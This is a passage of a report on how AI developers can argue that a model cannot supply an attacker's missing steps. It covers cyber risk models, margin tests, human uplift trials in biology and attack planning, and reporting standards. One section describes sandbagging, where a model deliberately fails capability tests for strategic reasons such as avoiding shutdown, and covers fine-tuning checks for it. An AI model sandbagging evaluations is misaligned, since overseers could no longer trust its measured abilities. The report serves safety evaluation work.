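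SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, took a similar approach to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), which presents nine risk models. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They used past cases, threat intelligence and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.

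The researchers then estimated how each of the four quantities would change if an attacker had help from an AI system that reached a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine models, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, they sampled repeatedly from the range of estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

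In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the total risk. The risk was significantly higher still for a system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four quantities contributed to the increase, so setting a tolerance for the chance of success at each step would limit only part of the increase.

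These results are expert judgements about what a benchmark score implies, not measurements of people using AI. Eight of the nine models also rely on simulated experts. Where Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts predicted a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the risk from more capable systems.

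### Whether the numbers are reliable enough to use

Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold in their cyber template because they considered it too hard to evaluate reliably. SaferAI's researchers think numbers are worth producing anyway. They argue that a capability threshold doesn't measure risk, so a company that relies on one can't tell whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. They also point out that explicit estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree.

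The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Both would presumably reject a safety case that relied on a single estimate of annual damage. They disagree about whether imperfect numbers are useful in the meantime.

One argument for using numbers is that it is easier to notice when they are wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing changes, the model clearly needs revising. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. But they also acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI.

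For biological attacks, it could take decades to find out that an estimate was wrong. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.15%, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in 30 years. If it were 1%, the chance would still be 74%, so 30 years without an epidemic would do little to show which figure was right. Experts can't easily settle the question either. Righetti notes that they have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even when using similar models.

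The number of attempts is especially uncertain. In SaferAI's exercise, the experts' estimates of uplift varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. A more useful model may attract more attackers, and defenders may respond by spending more on prevention. A developer that uses last year's figure for *N* would miss both effects.

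Still, a rough estimate can be good enough if the uplift is far above or below the tolerance. In the five-step example, the novice's uplift is 17 times the tolerance, so the model would exceed it even if the developer had overestimated the number of attempts tenfold. The skilled individual's uplift is less than four times the tolerance, so the same error would change the result. If he could plausibly make anywhere from 1 to 40 attempts a year, the tolerance for him would range from 31 points to less than 1. The developer should use the stricter figure, because the looser one would allow an uplift of 30 points.

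## Testing whether the model supplies one step

The sub-claim for an actor–step pair is that the model's uplift at that step stays within the tolerance. To support it, a developer needs a task that stands in for the step, a measurement of how well the actor does the task without the model, and a serious effort to get the model's best performance. The measured uplift has to be within the tolerance even after allowing for chance.

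In the five-step example, the skilled individual has a 10% chance of completing step three without the model, and his tolerance is 8 percentage points. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise his chance above 18%.

### The task, the baseline and the elicitation

The test task should require the same skill as the real step, and it helps if the task is easier. A model that fails an easier task would presumably fail the real step too, but passing it proves little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, uses this reasoning in one of its invented examples. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. The developer would treat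 a higher score as only minor evidence of a dangerous ability.

That threshold is reasonable for a claim about the model's own skill but too lenient for a claim that the model cannot supply a missing step. Suppose an undergraduate scores 60% and the model 55%, and their errors are independent. At least one of them would be right on 82% of the questions, so an undergraduate who knew when to trust the model could gain 22 points. The developer should measure how the model does on the questions that people in the profile get wrong.

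An easy test also stops being useful once models do well on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI ran in a version where each question had one correct answer to pick. Its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. When the test's designers required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

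The baseline has to come from people who fit the profile and have the time and tools it specifies. Many published results have no human baseline. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. Participants also need a good reason to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group makes the baseline too low and so overstates the model's risk. In a trial that compares people with and without the model, poor motivation could also understate the risk, because people who don't care about the result may not try to get much out of the model.

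Testers should draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attacker could. Goemans and colleagues say that to match a sophisticated attacker, testers should give the model tools, build software that lets it work through many steps, and fine-tune it. Testers should keep improving these methods on separate practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work brings little gain. Zhang cites AISI research finding that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they can process more text, so earlier tests with small computing budgets underestimated what attackers could do.

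Testers can't match every attacker. A state might fine-tune a model on a private collection of vulnerabilities, and users usually find better methods after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds to allow for this. In a missing-step argument, that means the measured uplift should be below the tolerance by some margin. If the developer expects better methods to increase the uplift by 30% while the model is in use, the uplift measured today must be about 6 points or less to stay within a tolerance of 8 points.

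### Starting the test at the step

In the five-step example, the model succeeds at step five in half of the runs that reach it, but it completes the first four steps by itself in only 0.36% of runs. A tester who ran the whole task 100 times would have a 70% chance of never seeing the model attempt step five. If the tester instead completed the first four steps and started the model at the fifth, 30 runs would produce about 15 successes.

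The developer therefore has to start a test at each missing step, with the earlier work already done. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), gives similar advice for any ability with several components. Evaluators should measure the components separately or make sure that one doesn't distort the measurement of another.

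The model should start with whatever the actor would have at that point, such as files, access, notes and earlier results. If the tester leaves out something the actor would have, the model may fail for a reason that wouldn't affect the actor. If the tester includes something the actor wouldn't have, such as knowledge of which route works, the test is too easy. The second mistake is safer, though it could make a harmless model look dangerous. Since the quality of real actors' earlier work would vary, the tester should try several starting points and count the model's best result.

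A step is complete when the actor has something he can use in the next one, so a correct answer that he can't understand doesn't complete the step. If he is missing two consecutive steps, the developer should also test them together, because the model might do the first in a way that makes the second easier. Testers can give the model occasional hints in place of the corrections the actor would make, but the hints should contain only what he would know.

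### What each kind of test can rule out

Testers have three main methods. They can run automated tests on the model, ask experts to play the attacker and look for harmful help (red-teaming), or run a trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

| Method | What a good result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | That the model alone completes the step more often than a stated rate, on tasks like those tested | That a person and the model do better together |
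| Expert red-teaming | That there is an easy way to get the missing help, if capable experts have searched hard for one | How much a less skilled person would gain |
| Human trial | An average uplift above a stated size, for people like the participants | A larger uplift for other people, or with more time or better methods |

Evaluators can easily repeat automated tests hundreds of times. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that these tests tend to measure what a machine can easily score, which may not be the ability that matters. It recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. For a missing-step argument, automated tests work best when the model can do the step alone and hand over the result, such as a piece of software. They work less well when the attacker and the model must work through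 the step together, as in troubleshooting.

Red-teaming can find help from the model that a fixed set of questions would miss. But Zhang notes that its results depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have. There are also usually too few experts to estimate a success rate. Experts may struggle to judge whether an answer would help a beginner, because they can fill in the gaps without noticing.

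Of these methods, only a human trial measures uplift directly. But Goemans and colleagues point out that the participants' motives and practical constraints may differ from those of real attackers.

It makes sense to begin with the automated test. If the model completes a step reliably and the actor could easily use the result, the sub-claim is probably false and a trial would add little. If the model fails, experts can look for better ways to use it, and trial participants can then learn the best methods the experts found. Without that teaching, a trial measures only what participants discover in the time available, while a real attacker might learn those methods from someone else.

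### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the model fails every run of an automated test. Its chance of success could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If the model fails in every run, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate, *p*, is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. An attacker who can make *k* attempts has a chance of up to 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> of succeeding at least once.

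| Runs, all failures | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound over 5 attempts | Upper bound over 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Thirty failures therefore provide almost no reassurance about an attacker who can try 50 times. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 50 attempts 64% of the time. To show that this attacker's chance of success is below 10%, a tester would need about 1,420 runs without a success, or 28 for each of the attacker's attempts. At $168 a run, the cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, the attacker would spend $8,400 and the tester about $240,000.

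The test can still be useful after a single success. One success in 100 runs raises the upper bound on the chance of success in one attempt from 3% to 4.7%, which might still be acceptable for an actor who can try only once or twice.

The number of attempts has to come from the actor profile, and it depends on whether the actor can recognise a success. The electrician could ask his assistant for 50 versions of the Portuguese form, but he can't read them, so picking one at random gives him no better chance than a single attempt. If he can submit a form and find out three months later whether the tax office accepts it, he gets four attempts a year. An attacker may be able to check a piece of software in seconds, in which case his limit is the cost of running the model. For laboratory work, the limit is more likely to be the time and materials each check uses.

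These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the model lacks a fact that the task requires, it may fail all 50 times for the same reason, and the attacker's chance of success will be lower than the formula gives. The developer can measure that chance directly by giving the model 50 attempts at each of many tasks and counting the tasks it completes at least once.

Repeating the same tasks can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a tester runs ten tasks 30 times each and the model always fails. If the model either can or can't do a given task, the 300 runs amount to only ten trials, and the model could still be able to do 26% of similar tasks. Even 300 different tasks support a conclusion only about tasks like those, so a test built from one laboratory technique or one kind of software is weak evidence about another.

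### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A human trial often reports no significant difference between the groups. This means that the results could plausibly have arisen by chance if the model had no effect. It doesn't mean that the effect is small. A very small trial will rarely find a significant difference, so a developer could get this result for almost any model by recruiting too few people.

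A test against a margin reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the uplift is at least as large as the tolerance, and the developer has to provide enough evidence to reject it. The testers calculate a 95% upper bound on the uplift and check that it is below the tolerance. Medical researchers use the same method, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one.

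These are invented results for the skilled individual, whose tolerance is 8 points:

| People in each group | Success without → with the model | Significant difference? | Upper bound on the uplift | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% → 20% | No | 22 points | Not shown |
| 250 | 10% → 11% | No | 6 points | Yes |
| 2,000 | 10% → 13% | Yes | 5 points | Yes |

In the smallest trial, twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The largest trial found a significant uplift, but it was small enough to accept. A developer that reported only significance would draw the wrong conclusion from both trials.

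Margin tests need many participants. If the model makes no difference, a trial for the skilled individual needs about 240 people in each group to have a 90% chance of passing. If the model adds 3 points, which is well within the tolerance, the trial needs about 700 in each group. The novice has a 5% baseline and a 2-point tolerance, so a novice trial would need about 2,000 people in each group even if the model were no help. For the organised group, the trial would need about 140 teams on each side.

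Few developers could run trials that large. The rest can sometimes use an easier task, or score the quality of each person's work instead of recording only success or failure, which gets more information from each participant. But then they need evidence that the easier task or the quality score predicts success at the real step.

Publishing the tolerance in advance stops a developer from getting an upper bound of 9 points and then setting the tolerance at 10.

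### Passing the test at every step

For the developer to claim that every step is within tolerance, the model has to pass a separate margin test at each one. Each test should have at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose uplift is at or above the tolerance.

The developer doesn't need to make each test stricter to account for running several, because the claim requires every test to pass. Suppose the model exceeds the tolerance at one of five steps. The developer will wrongly conclude that all five are within tolerance only if the test at that step passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Passing the other four doesn't make that mistake more likely. If one pass out of five were enough to support the claim, each test would have to be stricter, because running more tests would make it more likely that at least one passed by luck.

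A harmless model may fail at least one test by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. With 24 tests, one for each actor–step pair, that chance falls to 8%. For a harmless model to have a 90% chance of passing all five tests, it must have about a 98% chance of passing each one. The test for the skilled individual then requires about 380 people in each group instead of 240.

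A developer whose model fails the test will be tempted to run it again. If the model's uplift is exactly at the tolerance, three tries give it a 14% chance of passing at least once, almost three times the intended error rate. The original plan should therefore specify any repeats and allow for them in its calculations, and the developer should report every trial, including those the model failed.

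### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model may do badly on a test of an ability it has. The simplest reason is that it refuses to answer, and testers shouldn't count refusals as failures when arguing that a model lacks an ability. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were on during each test and, where refusals affected the result, how many questions the model refused.

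Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse avoids most of this problem, but McCaslin and colleagues note that removing safeguards sometimes makes a model perform worse. They mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. Testing both versions and using the higher score at each step is safer.

A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly for a strategic reason, such as avoiding shutdown. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, and that it was less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. The first point may not be true of later models, so a new safety case needs new evidence. Sandbagging may also be more relevant to misuse than they suggested, because a model that hid an ability from testers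 might still use it to help someone who didn't seem to be testing it.

Sandbagging would undermine the calculations about repeated failures. If a model fails 300 times on purpose, the 1% upper bound applies only to its success rate while sandbagging, and its success rate at full effort could be higher.

The main check Goemans and colleagues suggest is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well. They argue that a model couldn't keep hiding an ability through this training without a sudden, large jump in its capabilities. The developer can look for such a jump by comparing the model with smaller or earlier ones in the same family. But fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability if the examples are poor or show a method that doesn't suit the model, or if the model doesn't apply what it learned to new tasks.

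When testing a single harmful step, the tester can also give the model a harmless task that needs the same skill. If the model does well on the harmless task but badly on the harmful one, it may be refusing or sandbagging, or it may lack some specific knowledge. The developer should find out which before counting the failure as evidence of inability. Similar scores on both tasks are mildly reassuring, though a model could hide the skill in both.

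### Reporting the result

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria. They cover the threat each test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline and the interpretation. Several would help a reviewer judge a missing-step argument. Under these, the developer should state in advance what score would rule an ability in or out, list the computing limits and tools, and give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It should also say what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this publicly or with a credible outside party before testing.

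Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. All three came out before the standard, and the researchers chose them for being among the most detailed available. But without the elicitation details and falsification conditions, a reader couldn't tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked the ability or only that the test was weak.

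The standard covers only how well a test is reported, so a report can meet every criterion and still describe a bad test. The standard's first version does not cover red-teaming or human trials, and neither does the international network's guidance. For each pairing of an actor with a step, a developer should also report the actor profile, the point at which the test started, the number of attempts, the tolerance, and the upper bound on the uplift.

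Some of this may be too sensitive to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes publishing participant profiles, methods of analysis and the main findings, but sharing full threat models and detailed results only within trusted networks. The public might then learn that a developer tested a step, but not which one. McCaslin and colleagues accept such omissions if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen the missing details and provides a statement for the report.

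## What trials with human participants show about single steps

Researchers have published only a few trials comparing people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. The four main ones tested beginners on biology or attack planning. None of the researchers set out to show that a model cannot supply an attacker's missing steps, so a developer citing a trial has to work out which actor and which step it covers, and how large an uplift its results cannot rule out.

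### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that use harmless materials but together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them had only the internet, and the other 77 also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone could try each task as often as they liked, and the graders didn't know who had used a model.

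The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models and five without completed all three. Neither this difference nor the differences on the individual tasks were statistically significant.

| Task | Internet only → with models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% → 82% | +4 (−9 to 17) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
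| Cell culture | 55% → 69% | +14 (−2 to 28) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% → 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% → 18% | +6 (−5 to 18) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% → 10% | +4 (−6 to 13) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% → 5.2% | −1 (−10 to 7) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

These results could support a claim with a large tolerance. For people like these, using models from mid-2025, the last row rules out a rise of more than about 7 percentage points in the chance of completing the core tasks. That is below the 10-point rise in Righetti's threshold, although his threshold concerns graduates and a virus as complex as influenza. But the tolerance for the novice in the five-step example was 2 points, and no row rules out a rise larger than that.

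The ratios are much less reassuring because so few people succeeded in either group. The models could have made people 2.6 times as likely to complete the core tasks, or 4.4 times as likely to complete RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if a model had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

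### The estimate of 1.4 times

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical analysis chosen after seeing the results. They estimated that models make success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a reduction in success, no effect and a doubling. An uplift of more than 2.6 times is therefore unlikely at a typical task, but the claim that a model cannot supply an attacker's missing steps covers every step, including untypical ones. The uplift could have been larger than that for RNA quantification or virus production.

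A typical uplift can also compound over several steps, since a factor of 1.42 at each of three steps multiplies to 2.9. The researchers' pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks is lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), presumably because the models helped little with cloning.

The evidence of uplift is strongest for cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. In the full trial, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers had expected beginners to find this task difficult because it relies on know-how that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half managed it with the internet alone. Under the 50% rule, cell culture is therefore not a missing step for these novices, so a developer who tested only missing steps would have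 skipped the task where models helped most clearly.

People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. The researchers tracked 22 stages, and more people with models than without reached 21 of them. That progress didn't lead to more people completing the core tasks in eight weeks, but it might help an attacker who has a year to complete them.

In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. Five people managed both, but fewer than two would have if success at one task had nothing to do with success at the other. Multiplying the average success rates in an actor–step table would therefore have badly underestimated the novices' baseline for completing both tasks.

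People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so some of the 6-point difference at virus production comes from the earlier task. Assuming everyone who produced virus had fully passed cell culture, about 21% of those who passed it without models went on to produce virus, compared with about 26% of those who passed it with models. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the models may have helped some weaker participants pass cell culture.

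The trial also measured only what beginners got out of a chatbot after four hours of general training. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image for the model to look at, and the heaviest users did no better at cell culture than the lightest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and I think a developer should take that warning literally. The trial supports a claim about beginners who had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

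### Amazon's trial of attack planning

Amazon ran a larger trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for a hypothetical attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Each participant worked on one of the four CBRN domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Outside the nuclear domain, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Amazon gave each participant a description of the attacker to imitate, with a budget of $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear scenario.

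Experts who didn't know which plans came from people with the model scored each plan four to six times. They scored each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, then scored the plan as a whole. This is a good way to fill in an actor–step table, which requires the chance of completing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded. But the scores are experts' opinions of a written plan, and a person who can describe a step well may still be unable to do it.

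Amazon divided the participants into three groups. One planned with the model from the start, and one planned without it. The third planned without it on the first day and later revised their plans with it. This let Amazon measure both generative uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift, its help in improving an existing plan.

Uplift counted as material only if at least one score improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant after correcting for the number of scores. Only the radiological domain met these criteria, although Gupta and colleagues mention only generative uplift in describing that result. Amazon then added training data aimed at the areas where the model had helped, updated its content filter and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

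That was a sensible response to the finding, but the second test isn't evidence that the model is incapable. The filter is a safeguard, and the extra training may have taught the model to refuse instead of removing what it knew. The result therefore belongs in an argument from safeguards.

### A rule that guards against false alarms

With dozens of scores in each domain, some would look significant by luck, so the correction and the double requirement protect Amazon against false alarms. They also make Amazon more likely to miss real uplift, which is the error to guard against in an inability argument.

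Suppose 45 people plan with a model and 90 without it, and experts score each plan out of 100 on 30 measures. On one measure, the model truly raises the average score by 10 points, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. An ordinary test would detect that improvement about 78% of the time. Correcting for testing 30 measures lowers this to about 34%. If a second comparison is equally sensitive and independent of the first, both will detect the improvement only about 12% of the time.

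A developer making an inability argument would use the margin tests described earlier and require a good result in both comparisons. If the tolerance is 10% of the scale, the two rules lead to these conclusions:

| Result for one score | Amazon's rule | Rule for an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Large, significant uplift in both comparisons | Material uplift | Not within tolerance |
| Large, significant uplift in only one | No material uplift | Not within tolerance |
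| No significant uplift, but an upper bound above the tolerance | No material uplift | Not shown |
| Upper bounds below the tolerance in both | No material uplift | Within tolerance |

The second row matters because an attacker can choose how to use the model. In the chemical domain, the model improved existing plans' operational scores, such as the chance of avoiding the police, but not their technical scores. Gupta and colleagues describe this uplift as approaching their threshold. Someone who already had a plan and lacked only operational skill might find this help very useful.

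Like any fixed margin, the minimum of 10% of the scale can also miss a large relative increase. A model could raise the chance of completing a stage from 2% to 11%, and that 9-point increase would fall below the minimum.

Gupta and colleagues also compare the experts' estimates for whole plans with the record of past plots. Of 387 known chemical plots, 55% led to the use of an agent, so they set the threshold for chemical plans at 55%. The radiological threshold is only 7%, because 3 of 42 plots got that far. The threshold is therefore hardest to reach in the domain where attackers have most often succeeded. To find uplift overall, they also require a model to exceed this threshold, although an uplift claim should rest on a comparison with people who planned without the model.

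The trial has one flaw, which errs on the side of caution because it could overstate the model's uplift. Nobody revised a plan without the model on the second day, so some of the uplift in the revised plans may come from the four extra hours of work. Bringing the control group back for the second day would have solved this.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), reports much larger gains on tasks that people can do at a computer. The researchers gave 57 biology novices questions from eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They described the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high.

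On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts with only the internet scored 22%. These results make it hard for a developer to claim that the models don't help novices answer such questions. But only ten people did the six sets of short questions, so the trial tested many questions on few kinds of people.

Models gave no advantage on one set, Long-Form Virology, where people scored 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers suspect the advantage disappeared because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, models were mainly helping people find the right source, and an attacker who already had it would gain much less. But refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected this set. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift"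 as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support.

On several tests, the models did better alone than novices did with their help. The best model scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25%. An attacker who copied the model's answers would therefore have done better than the average participant. For a step that produces an answer or a file, the developer should compare the trial with an automated test of the model alone and use the higher success rate.

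### A pilot with ten people

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. A final test confirmed the product for three of the four and two of the three.

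With so few people, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates between the two groups runs from about −31 to 60 percentage points, so the pilot is consistent with a large effect in either direction. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

The pilot is more useful for its advice on method. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. This is like starting an automated test at the missing step, and doing it in the larger laboratory trial would have provided far more data on virus production. Testers should still report separately on the people who passed the earlier segments, since those people are more like the attackers who would get that far.

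They also argue that uplift trials should describe how people use a model rather than aim for statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much. Watching people did reveal problems that a success rate would have missed, such as an earlier version of the assistant repeatedly telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. But an inability argument needs an upper bound, which description can't provide. For a very determined attacker, their rule of thumb is to have about 100 people in the model group to catch uplift that occurs 1% of the time, but a group of that size would have a 37% chance of containing no such case.

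### How the results fit together

Zhang and colleagues found large gains in answering questions, while Hong and colleagues found small or uncertain gains in the laboratory. The simplest explanation is that models help beginners much more with information than with practical work, which is a reason to expect them to help more at steps that end in an answer or a plan.

But in the laboratory trial, the clearest uplift was in cell culture, which is manual work. Models helped least with cloning, where people had to choose the right materials and analyse sequences, and the models often got both wrong. Amazon's trial found no material uplift in the biological domain, even though planning depends entirely on information. The trial's strict rule may explain some of that, as may the model, which the paper identifies only as a pre-release frontier model. A developer therefore can't safely predict the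 uplift at an untested step from the kind of work it involves.

Several common problems also make trials likely to understate uplift, which is dangerous for an inability argument because the model then seems less helpful to an attacker than it is. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines now include AI, so a control group may get AI help without looking for it. Participants might also use a chatbot after hours or share what they have learned. In the laboratory trial, the researchers blocked AI tools on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using some. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

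A 2025 RAND paper cited by Gupta and colleagues identifies recruitment, realism and statistical power as the main difficulties of such trials. Recruitment and power are the same problem, because a trial can rule out a small uplift only if enough suitable people take part. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, even though it needed only beginners.

### Skilled individuals and teams

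None of the four trials tested people who could already do most of a pathway, or people working as a team. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill, arguing that they can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would confuse existing skill with uplift. But the control group is meant to separate the two, and someone with a PhD in one field may still be unable to do a step from another.

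AI may give such people more uplift. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports mixed evidence on laboratory tasks and notes that uplift may depend on what the user already knows. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. Anyone arguing that AI cannot supply an attacker's missing steps should worry most about an expert with one such gap. In the laboratory trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, but all the participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists.

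Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes trials with experts and teams, but those trials concerned planning and used much older models. RAND compared 15 teams using models from summer 2023, and OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with GPT-4. Neither found a significant uplift, but with so few participants, that is only weak evidence that the uplift was small.

A trial with skilled people could be shorter than the eight weeks the novices needed, because each person would attempt only the step they lack. If the step has several equivalent versions, each person could do some with the model and some without, so the trial would need fewer people. Teams are harder to test, because each team counts as only one result and the trial would need many of them. The four studies provide no direct evidence about these actors, so a developer should mark the sub-claims about them as untested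 until someone runs such trials.

### How long a result lasts

The newest models in the laboratory trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants got access to them only partway through the trial. The computer-based study used models of about the same age, and the pilot used the older o1. A finding that these models gave little help is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The cloning result may become outdated soonest, because it depended on errors in sequence analysis, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer of them.

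A finding of large uplift stays valid longer than a finding of little uplift, since a later model with its safeguards off will probably help at least as much. But a new model may appear to add little if it is measured against a baseline in which attackers already have the older one.

Repeating a large trial for every model release isn't practical. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large trials, finding exactly where models helped, and building automated tests of those points for later models. A developer could use the same tests to decide whether an old upper bound still applies. If the new model does clearly better than the models in the trial where participants got stuck, the bound no longer holds and the step needs a new trial. If it does no better, the old result is still useful, as long as people haven't learned to use models more effectively since then.

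## Combining the doubt left in the sub-claims

Even after careful testing, an assessor will have some doubt about each sub-claim, meaning they think there is some chance it is false. The claim that the model cannot supply the missing steps holds only if every sub-claim holds, so small doubts about many sub-claims can amount to a large doubt about the whole argument.

### Doubt and harm

Doubt about a sub-claim is easy to confuse with the harm that would follow if it were false. Suppose an assessor has 10% doubt about one sub-claim, whose failure would add $1 million a year in damage, and 1% doubt about another, whose failure would add $1 billion. The first is ten times as likely to be false, but its expected damage is $100,000 a year, compared with $10 million for the second, so the developer should worry much more about the second.

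A developer needs both quantities to show that it has met a limit on harm. If *D* is the doubt about the whole argument, then

yearly chance of a catastrophe = (1 − *D*) × *r*<sub>right</sub> + *D* × *r*<sub>wrong</sub>

where *r*<sub>right</sub> is the yearly chance if the argument is right and *r*<sub>wrong</sub> the yearly chance if it is wrong. The sample objective from Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in ten million a year. Suppose the chance is zero if the argument is right. With 5% doubt, the model meets the objective only if the chance is below two in a million when the argument is wrong. If that chance were one in a thousand, the doubt would have to be below one in ten thousand, which no realistic set of trials could achieve. An inability argument is therefore unlikely to meet such a strict objective by itself.

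### From a test's error rate to a doubt

If a margin test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model, the doubt left after a pass can be higher or lower than 5%. It also depends on how likely the assessor thought excessive uplift was before the test, and on how often a harmless model would pass.

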